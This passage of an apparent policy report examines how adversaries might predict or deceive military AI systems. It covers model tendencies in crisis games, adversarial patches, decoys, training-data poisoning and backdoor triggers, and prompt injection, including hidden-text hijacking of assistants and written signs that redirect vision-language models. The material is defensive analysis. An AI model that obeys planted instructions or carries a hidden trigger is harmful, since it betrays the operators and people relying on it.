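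These tendencies varied by subject. Gemini and GLM each declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis. Every model almost always answered no when asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons.

ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat 8 per cent of the time and GLM 23 per cent. The difference is real, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a single decision. Whichever model was advising an opponent, the best guess in any one crisis would be that it would not recommend a nuclear threat, and that guess would be right 92 per cent of the time for ERNIE and 77 per cent for GLM. An outsider who could see only the recommendations would need roughly 30 to 40 crises to tell the two models apart with odds of 20 to 1. Someone with access to both models could collect that many answers in minutes.

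### Random variation and changes in the question

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of this variation depends on the temperature setting, and the 2024 study of military crises found that models became steadily more consistent at lower temperatures. Commanders want the same advice for the same facts, so a force has good reason to make its system consistent, but this also makes the system easier to predict.

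The models' nuclear recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure in the wording. Across the eight models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may reflect real policy, since models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

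*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reported that the language of the prompt affected strategy in repeated games more than the choice of model did. An adversary who tested a commercial model in their own language might learn of a tendency that English-speaking staff never encounter.

Forecasts also get worse as a crisis goes on. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as students who had played four crisis simulations. The models picked the students' option 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. They also agreed less with one another in the second round. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of a simulated race to develop AI, showing models the arithmetic behind their options changed only 3.3 per cent of first-round decisions, and most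 of the differences came in later rounds.

Small errors are enough to cause this. An adversary that forecast each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only 35 per cent of the time, if the errors were independent. A model might also be harder to predict when its side is losing badly. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of models' military decisions, found that models whose simulated forces were badly outmatched often abandoned doctrine, and either withdrew too early or attacked when they could not win.

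### New versions

A habit is useful only while it lasts. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Among them was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The developer was the best predictor of how often a model cooperated, ahead of its size or generation, yet successive models from one developer could differ widely:

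| Model family | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic's four larger models | Between 69.0% and 71.5% throughout |

The change in OpenAI's small models did not extend to the larger GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Even so, an adversary that had studied one of the small models would have badly misjudged its successor. Anthropic's larger models remained stable across updates, so updating a model does not always change its behaviour.

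Some behavior was almost completely predictable. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth. An opponent could rely on this pattern only because the rules specified which round was last, and real opponents seldom know when a confrontation will end.

None of these studies tested a military system. Developers have since released newer models, and Jensen and colleagues say their findings hold only for the versions they examined. The studies are good evidence that language models can have measurable tendencies, but poor evidence of what any armed force's system would recommend today.

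### One model, many units

The 183rd Division's odd message format gave away one German division, but the call-sign rule for the German cavalry exposed every division it covered. A model that many units share is like the call-sign rule, because what an adversary learns from one unit may apply to all the others.

Suppose 20 units face the same kind of situation, and any given model has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. If the units use 20 unrelated models, on average one unit gets a misleading answer, and the chance that all 20 do is negligible. If they share one model, the average is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every unit gets the misleading answer. An adversary that discovers that the shared model misreads the situation can then expect the same mistake from every unit.

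*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes widespread reliance on a few models as a source of "single points of failure". It also warns that models from separate developers may share weaknesses, so buying from several suppliers may help less than their number suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software security, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

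Developers often make a smaller model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that defects in the larger model may pass to every model distilled from it. A force could therefore run several differently named models that share the same weakness.

Sharing a model also helps the defender, because one correction can reach every unit that uses it. If units used separate models, each model would need its own investigation, and some units might never learn that theirs had a fault.

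### Updates, commanders and classified tuning

The simplest way to counter an adversary that has studied a model is to replace the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 officials expected to complete that move by October. What a foreign service had learned about Claude's behavior would then be a poor guide to the replacement models on those networks.

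Frequent updates protect less if the new model is also public. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models, an adversary could start testing a model on the day it came out, up to a month before American units had it. A staff may also remain somewhat predictable after an update if it keeps the same prompts, forms and approval steps, much as a navy's way of handling messages tended to survive new codes.

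Human decision-makers add uncertainty, since a commander may reject a recommendation for reasons no model contains. Suppose an adversary can forecast the recommendation 70 per cent of the time and the commander accepts 80 per cent of recommendations, whether or not the adversary foresaw them. The adversary then correctly forecasts an accepted recommendation 56 per cent of the time. A commander who accepts nearly every recommendation adds almost no protection. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that faults in such systems can carry through to decisions on the use of force even where a human remains formally in control. Commanders also have habits of their own, as the weekly helicopter landings in South Korea showed.

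Fine-tuning on classified data should make the public version of a model a less reliable guide to how the military version behaves. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy military-tuned versions of the most advanced models. A model's instructions, the documents it searches and the tools it can use may change its behaviour further, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately. But no public study appears to measure how many of a commercial model's tendencies remain after military tuning. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that states might build military models without any commercial base, which would leave adversaries no public version to study. They add that an adversary who could observe such a model's outputs could still extract information about it.

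Even with a perfect copy of the model, an adversary would face some uncertainty. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns commanders that no AI system can fully predict what the enemy will do. The warning also applies to an adversary trying to forecast a force that uses AI. The adversary could use the copy to see how the model answers a given question, but would still have to guess which question the staff will ask and which reports the model will be given.

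Knowing a model's tendency is therefore most useful to an adversary that meets the same system many times. If that knowledge raises the chance of predicting a response from 50 to 60 per cent, the adversary will predict about 100 more responses correctly over 1,000 encounters. In a single crisis, it would still have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

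## Can an adversary deceive a military AI system through what it sees and reads?

An adversary who cannot predict a model's answers may still be able to choose its inputs. Armed forces deceived machines in this way long before AI, and some of those cases are better documented than any since.

### Foil and jungle sensors

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of foil-coated paper strips, code-named Window. The strips reflected radar, so German screens filled with false aircraft and the operators could no longer guide fighters or aim guns at the real ones. Britain lost 12 of the 791 bombers it sent, well below its usual rate.

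Britain and Germany had both understood the foil trick for over a year, but each had held back for fear that the other would copy it. Within weeks of its use over Hamburg, German fighters were hunting by eye over the burning cities, and by early 1944 many carried a new radar that the existing foil hardly affected. That March, Britain lost 95 of 795 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg. Moonlight and a long straight route contributed to the loss, but foil also protected the bombers less than it had over Hamburg.

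The records are much poorer for the American sensor line on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. From late 1967, aircraft dropped thousands of sensors that picked up sound and ground vibration. A computer centre in Thailand used their signals to estimate where trucks were moving and to direct air strikes. Exaggerated claims about the results are well documented. According to a 1971 US Senate staff report, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than were thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

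According to a popular story, North Vietnamese soldiers fooled the sensors with tape recordings of trucks and bags of urine hung in trees. The historian Paul Edwards repeats it in *The Closed World* (1996). The recordings are plausible, since many of the sensors were microphones. The urine detail probably comes from accounts of a different device, a chemical detector that American helicopters carried mainly over South Vietnam. The story is usually told without a date, place or unit, and the inflated truck counts don't confirm it, because pilots bombing at night could overcount without any decoys.

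### Measure and countermeasure

The foil is the kind of case that Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, had in mind when they compared military AI with the electronic warfare of the Second World War. Their study, from the American research organisation RAND, dates from 2022. It argues that each side's devices will fail at some point, and that the side that recovers faster gains the advantage. Recovery takes three steps, and the estimates for AI differ greatly between them:

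| Step | Time needed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is deceiving the model | Highly variable | Luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Develop a correction or new tactics | Days to weeks | Engineers and examples of the deception |
| Put the correction into use | Hours for software, weeks for people | Distribution and training |

German radar operators noticed the foil at once because its echoes covered their screens. A force whose model has stopped detecting some enemy vehicles may not notice, and then its engineers can't fix the problem, however fast they work.

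### Evasion in the laboratory and outdoors

An image classifier learns statistical patterns from its training pictures, including some that mean nothing to a person. Evasion attacks exploit these patterns. A researcher who has the model, or a similar one, can calculate which changes to a picture would most increase the model's error, and the changed picture may still look normal to a human.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much the attacker needs to know. They trained a simple classifier to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did correctly 73 per cent of the time, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge:

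| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the uninformed attacker made the classifier nearly useless. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, at least when the model is simple and the attacker can alter every pixel.

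A real attacker can rarely edit the image itself, because someone else's camera takes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested printed patterns outdoors, attaching them to a Jeep that they drove through high desert and brush and filmed from a drone. In digital images, the patterns had cut detection to nearly zero for all three models tested. Outdoors, they worked only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the models detected the Jeep again, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the models.

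The researchers concluded from this that a useful pattern might have to be the size of a football field, which would suit only stationary targets. They added that even a pattern that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for the system to track a vehicle. That calculation assumes that each frame is an independent test. But successive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works on one will probably work on the next, and the real gaps between failures could be much longer.

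Two outdoor studies from 2026 broadly support the RAND result but don't settle the question. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared three arrangements of printed patterns against a detector they knew completely. The arrangement that did best in simulation, where it cut the detector's confidence score by 85.51 per cent, was not the best outdoors. Another arrangement worked better there, leaving the score at about 20 to 34 per cent of its normal level. The patterns therefore had a physical effect, though a lower score doesn't always mean that the detector misses the vehicle.

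Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their designs to colours that their own printer could reproduce and detail that a distant camera could see. They compared each design with another object of the same size. Most of the apparent success against detectors came simply from having an object on the vehicle, and the pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points.

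The physical test by Shrestha and colleagues found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. It could exclude only success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. A test with no successes in 21 independent attempts would leave about the same uncertainty. Shrestha and colleagues also review earlier physical tests, which had mixed results. One group reported that its patterns worked on real cars seen from above, while another found the task substantially harder than earlier work had suggested.

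These results suggest that printed patterns are a weak way to hide a moving vehicle from a distant camera. They provide much less evidence about whether the patterns would work against a small drone in the last seconds of an attack, when its camera is close enough to see fine detail.

### Cruder ways to fool a machine

Attackers have simpler methods than calculated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues tested several. In one experiment, software identified speakers from recordings of Mandarin Chinese with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. A sophisticated attack, which adds noise that a listener cannot hear, reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and degrading the recording too slightly for people to notice reduced it to 32 per cent. The sophisticated attack was designed for another kind of speech software, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the noise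 of a real radio link was enough to defeat it.

The researchers also simulated metal reflectors that cover a vehicle with a bright spot in radar images. The reflectors lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the detector on such images raised it to 56 per cent. The bright spot would also have drawn attention to the vehicle.

In the best-known story of a crude deception, US Marines evaded a system designed to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. DARPA, which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, was building the system. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines walked around in front of it for six days to give it training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held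 a stripped fir tree in front of him.

Phil Root of DARPA described the test to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA (2019) confirms that Root managed a programme that tested such systems with marines in California, but the account of the boxes rests on his recollection alone. He was in charge, though, and had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed the programme. Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on examples of people crawling, crouching and carrying things would be harder to fool, but the marines would then have tried something else.

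The marines understood that the software had been trained on images of people walking, so they moved in other ways. They did not need to know how it worked. A human sentry would have been suspicious of giggling coming from a box, even without having encountered it before.

Decoys, by contrast, make a force see something that isn't there. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian forces had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to advertise the success. The decoys fooled people watching drone video, so the episode is evidence that decoys work in a modern war, but it doesn't show whether AI is especially vulnerable to them.

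Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, as satellite photographs from 2023 show. Observers first suggested that the tyres were protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for image-recognition software to identify an aircraft. That is an American official's interpretation, and no published test measures the tyres' effect. Ukrainian drones hit some bombers with tyres on their wings in June 2025, but human operators were watching the video from many of those drones, so the attack doesn't show whether the tyres confuse a machine.

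### Testing fielded systems

DARPA set up its SABER programme because almost nobody had tried these attacks on real military equipment in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), this is because researchers in most earlier demonstrations controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

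SABER plans to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems that could be in service within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's briefing to potential contractors (Bastian 2025), describes two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. A vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and manages 12 under attack keeps 60 per cent of its performance. In the other, the red team tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. The scoring also counts the time and money each attack takes, which is a sensible way to compare crude and sophisticated methods, because a cheap attack that does moderate harm can outscore an elaborate one.

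The red team may combine physical tricks, electronic warfare and break-ins, which is closer to what an enemy would do than using a printed pattern alone. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract for software and field tests under the programme. No results appear to be public, and the most useful ones may stay secret because part of the programme is classified.

### Poisoned data

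An enemy can poison a model's training data years before a battle. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, imagine an enemy that paints a red star on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, whenever it suspects that someone is photographing them. A model trained on the photographs learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles. When war comes, the enemy removes the stars and may paint them on civilian vehicles. Starck and colleagues compare this with QUICKSILVER, the false army that the Allies showed the Germans in 1944. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that an enemy can corrupt the data without breaking into a computer system, because the photographs are of its own vehicles.

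A more precise form of poisoning leaves the model working normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a classifier recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a yellow square on them, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. Such a model would pass ordinary tests, because the testers would have no reason to include the square.

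In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a trigger in language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison, but in these tests the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

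Poisoned documents are also harder to find in a larger collection. If 250 documents in a collection of 250 million are poisoned, an inspector who reads 100 at random has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of reading one of them. If a force tunes a model on 10,000 of its own documents and 250 are poisoned, the same inspector has a 92 per cent chance of reading at least one, but would still have to recognise it.

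The 2025 experiment is weak evidence about whether an attacker could make a model quietly give bad advice on one subject. Its trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which a user would notice and which is probably easier to cause. The models were much smaller than the most advanced ones, and the experiment did not show whether the pattern continues at larger scale. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters.

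Corrupting the files that an AI system depends on may be easier than corrupting what it learns. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, report that in early 2024 more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, were found to contain hidden programs that could run on the computer of anyone who opened them. In late 2022, attackers had published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and some developers' computers installed it automatically. The package copied usernames, network addresses and the contents of users' home folders. These thefts and break-ins are good evidence that attackers can reach the AI supply chain, but they are not evidence that anyone has secretly changed how a military model makes decisions.

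*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal by US Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants, makes the most alarmed case. He compares poisoning with the work of Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit that studied the control systems of Ukraine's power grid and used them to cut the electricity in 2022. He expects attackers to use the same patient method against military AI, and points out that a trigger implanted in one widely used model would pass to every application built on it. The comparison is reasonable, but he cites no case of anyone poisoning a military AI system.

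### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection is possible because a language model takes in its user's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. It generates each token from all of that text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. The attacker needs neither training data nor a calculated pattern.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an attack on a recruiter's AI assistant that scores job applications. An applicant adds hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and approve the application. David C compares this attack, known as prompt injection, with an older one in which attackers typed database commands into web forms that expected data. Engineers largely solved that problem by making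 databases treat all form input as data. A language model has no such boundary between data and instructions, so he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency similarly described the weakness as intrinsic to the technology in 2023.

Developers can make the attack harder, for example by marking outside material as data or training models to give priority to their instructions. David C accepts that these methods reduce the risk but warns against any product that claims to stop the attack. He advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit what the model can then do. If the remaining risk is too great, he says, a language model may be unsuitable.

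In 2025 security researchers showed that an outsider could hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot, a civilian assistant that searches a company's emails and files, by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The evidence that Copilot could be hijacked is strong, because Microsoft confirmed the fault and repaired it. The attack was only a demonstration, though, and Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

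Written instructions can also reach a model through a camera. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs placed in view of systems whose models interpret both images and text. The signs changed the decisions of a drone choosing an emergency landing site, a driving system and an object-tracking system, with success rates of up to 93 per cent. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gave a model edited street photographs and told it to drive ahead. The model obeyed a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT". In another scene it drove on past a sign saying the road was closed.

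A filter is not enough, because a vehicle that ignored all writing would miss the road closure and one that obeyed all writing would follow the billboard. *CHAI* therefore argues that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. A defence that the 2026 paper proposes made this distinction and ignored the billboard, but a handful of edited scenes is weak evidence that it would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

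Armed forces have a particular difficulty here because intelligence staff spend much of their time reading captured documents, intercepted messages and foreign websites, all of which come from people with a reason to plant instructions. David C repeats a rule from other engineers that a model handling someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads enemy documents would therefore have no access to anything the enemy should not see and no power to act. It could still summarise the documents, but an agent that also searched secret databases or sent orders would break the rule. The rule would not stop a model from repeating a lie that the enemy had planted instead of an instruction.

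### Access, cost and cross-checking

Sceptics make three main arguments, and their strength varies with the method. One is that attackers lack access. This is a strong argument against calculated patterns, which work best when the attacker has the model. Smith and Ingram add that an attacker who has already broken into the network can usually do something simpler and more damaging than mathematical evasion. The argument fails for decoys, hidden instructions and red stars, because the attacker only has to put them where a camera will see them or a model will read them. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a security assistant that reads planted text and downgrades a serious alert. No password or server is compromised, so a conventional security test would find no intrusion.

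Another argument is that simple camouflage is cheaper. The speech experiment and the marines support it, but it concerns which trick an enemy will choose. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since camouflage may fool it too. Zhang and colleagues found that AI added no new practical weakness to radar imaging, because anything that hid a vehicle from the model relied on the physics of radar. The marines' box is different, because a person watching the same camera picture would probably have caught them.

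The last argument is that several sensors can check one another. A pattern printed to fool a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. If three sensors each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time.

Real sensors don't always fail independently. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving test car with a camera, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian. Two of the three kinds of sensor failed to recognise the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. This failure was accidental, but an enemy could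 deliberately target several sensors together, for example with a decoy that has the right shape, heat and radio signals, though that costs more than a wooden copy.

### Speed

Those who expect the most harm from deception point to the speed of automated decisions. During the campaign against Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of the targets in such a campaign were decoys, the attackers would waste 17 strikes a day, for a total of 34 if they noticed after two days and 357 if they noticed after three weeks. Whatever the share of decoys, a faster system wastes more strikes for each day that the deception goes unnoticed, and the RAND researchers found noticing to be the least predictable step. If poisoned data marked civilian vehicles as military ones, deaths would rise in the same proportion.

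Starck and colleagues conclude that a human must remain involved in any military use of AI. How much human involvement helps depends on the kind of error. Ten analysts who each work twelve hours a day can spend about 21 minutes on each of 340 daily targets, which may be enough to recognise a wooden launcher. With 1,000 proposed targets a day, they would have about seven minutes for each.

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, however, analysts reviewed only the model's detections and had no time to check the far larger number of images in which it found nothing. A hidden vehicle therefore has to fool only the model, while a decoy also has to fool a person.

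## Which countermeasures carry over from radio to AI, and what do they cost?

Having a person check what a machine detects takes up analysts' time, and every other defence against leakage or deception has a cost too. Armed forces learned many of these costs from radio. Five of their old measures have counterparts for AI, some much closer than others:

| Radio measure | AI counterpart | Main cost | Evidence for the AI measure |
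|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy traffic | Padding the traffic to and from a model | Bandwidth and delay | Strong for fixed links |
| Radio silence | Running the model on site | A smaller, weaker model on hardware that an enemy can capture | Clear in principle; no published field measurements |
| Changed call signs | Varying models and versions | More testing and less trust | Weak; no published test against an adversary |
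| Separate networks | Limits on the data that each user and program can open | Slower work and missed connections | Good for containing a theft; little on how much usefulness a force loses |
| Outside survey | Testing by an independent team | Skilled staff, and a written list of weaknesses to protect | Good record for the radio survey; few published results for military AI |

### Padding, the closest match

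The KW-26 machine and a modern constant-rate circuit both hide changes in traffic by sending at a constant rate, whether a clerk or a language model wrote the messages. American drones survived more often over North Vietnam after the KW-26 was installed, so this is good evidence for padding AI traffic too.

The cost depends on the rate. A circuit has to run fast enough for the busiest moment of the day, or its users must wait:

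| Constant rate | Data sent per day | Time to send a 3-megabyte photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 0.9 gigabytes | 5 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 8.6 gigabytes | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 kilobytes a second | 86 gigabytes | 3 seconds |

A headquarters that sends a model 500 written requests a day needs to transmit about 3 megabytes. On the circuit that constantly sends 100 kilobytes a second, more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic would be padding. This hardly matters on a fibre-optic cable that carries 10 gigabits a second, where the circuit uses less than a ten-thousandth of the capacity. On a satellite link that carries 2 megabits a second, it uses 40 per cent of the capacity day and night, and the constant signal makes the unit easier to find.

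A force could save bandwidth by running the circuit slowly and speeding it up when staff are busy, but if the circuit sped up before each operation, an observer would get the same warning that the padding was meant to remove. Sending a model's answer in groups of five tokens uses much less bandwidth than padding. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would then send a group every tenth of a second, a delay that few readers would notice. In the tests on commercial chatbots, however, grouping reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

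### Silence and smaller models

A unit that runs its model on site doesn't have to transmit its questions, but it can use only models that fit in its computers' memory. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At one byte each, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, while one with a trillion needs 1,000 gigabytes and a cluster of specialised processors, along with the power and cooling to run them.

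Smaller models generally make more mistakes. Suppose a distant model answers 95 per cent of a staff's questions correctly and a smaller local one answers 85 per cent. At 500 questions a day, the local model gives the staff 75 wrong answers instead of 25. Whether radio silence is worth 50 more mistakes a day depends on what the questions are about and how close the enemy is.

One compromise is to answer routine questions locally and send only the hard ones to the larger model. This cuts transmissions from 500 to perhaps 50, but a listener can learn more from each one, because it marks a moment when the staff had a problem it couldn't solve alone. A ship that broke radio silence drew attention for a similar reason.

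Local models are also useful when jamming cuts the link, as long as the unit has practised with them. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the chief information officer of US Strategic Command, told a conference that "you can't grow your PACE plan in the middle of a crisis", according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. A PACE plan sets out a unit's primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication.

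### Varied models, the weakest match

A radio station could change its call sign and work exactly as before, because friendly operators looked up the new one in a table. But users want a model for its behaviour, so a force can't change the behaviour an adversary has studied without also changing what its own staff receive. American helicopter rescue units in Vietnam kept their call signs because people in trouble needed something familiar, and familiarity matters even more in a model that people rely on under fire.

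Using more models and changing them more often also requires more testing. If a model makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent tests, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. A force with one model that changes once a year needs 3,000 tests a year for this, while a force with five models that each change monthly needs 180,000. If an expert takes five minutes to judge each answer, the 180,000 tests would take 15,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight people. The force would have to do as many tests again for every other kind of task.

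Staff learn from experience where a model tends to go wrong, and each replacement makes some of that knowledge obsolete. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators learn to distrust it and then stop using it in the field. Operators may also trust a new model too much because it is fluent.

The amount of protection is also uncertain. Suppose an adversary has a trick that always fools one of a force's five models, and the force picks a model at random each time. If the trick never fools the other four, it works 20 per cent of the time. If it fools each of them half the time, it works 60 per cent of the time. Research on shared weaknesses gives reason to expect some carry-over between models, but no published figure exists for military ones.

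Changing models makes more sense after a specific loss. Navies replaced codebooks they knew an enemy had captured, and a force that loses a drone with its model on board has the same reason to replace the model. The force would need a tested spare ready. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 may help, because it directs agencies to buy from several vendors. Its stated reason is to avoid dependence on one supplier, and it doesn't mention confusing an enemy.

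### Keeping data apart

Armed forces used to run separate networks to limit what a captured or careless user could reveal. The newer approach, zero trust, checks every request and assumes that no user, device or part of the network is safe by default. Finch wants forces to apply it to data as well as to people. Separate networks remain useful as a backup to these checks, since a fault in the checking software could otherwise expose everything.

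Information that is kept apart may never reach the person who needs it, as happened to Jellicoe at Jutland. This is a bigger problem with AI, because much of its value comes from connecting items in different stores. Jananne Swoopes, the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence, said at the conference where Durham-Ruiz spoke that data had to be integrated, automated and faster.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial in October 2026 of AI tools that decide how information should be classified. His memo said that wrong classifications were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning separate stores that do not connect. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated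 officials now make.

Faster decisions would also spread mistakes faster. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, so software that wrongly lowered the protection of one page in 1,000 would expose 140,000 pages. The software might still be an improvement, because the Air Force's notice about the system described high error rates and frequent over-classification by human officials. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He was more worried that an adversary could get secrets by piecing together many released items or from an ally with weaker security.

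NSPM-11, like Feinberg, favours wider sharing. It ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to start sharing data and models across separate networks within 120 days. Agencies can share more widely and still limit access if each user and agent can open only what a task requires, but someone has to define every task and keep the permissions up to date.

### Surveys and red teams

PURPLE DRAGON worked because its members followed whole operations and had no unit's reputation to defend. A red team for AI can be just as independent, but it usually looks for different problems. DARPA's SABER programme, for example, assesses whether an enemy can make a vehicle or drone fail, whereas PURPLE DRAGON's members looked for what an enemy could learn by watching. A closer counterpart would follow an AI-supported operation from the first prompt to the strike and record what each supplier, network and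 neighbouring unit revealed. No public programme appears to do this.

Independent testing takes skilled people away from other work and produces a list of weaknesses that the force must then keep secret. Its results also go out of date. The leaks that PURPLE DRAGON closed came back within a few years, and AI systems change faster than bombing routines did. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then fielding it indefinitely suited older military AI, which did one task and stayed fixed, but doesn't suit generative models.

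### Encryption after December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, governments and AI companies disclosed that some of the encryption in use is weaker than previously thought. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

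Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. This is less reassuring for armed forces than for bank customers, because the armed forces' opponents are the states most likely to be able to exploit the discovery.

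On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better software cannot fix them. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

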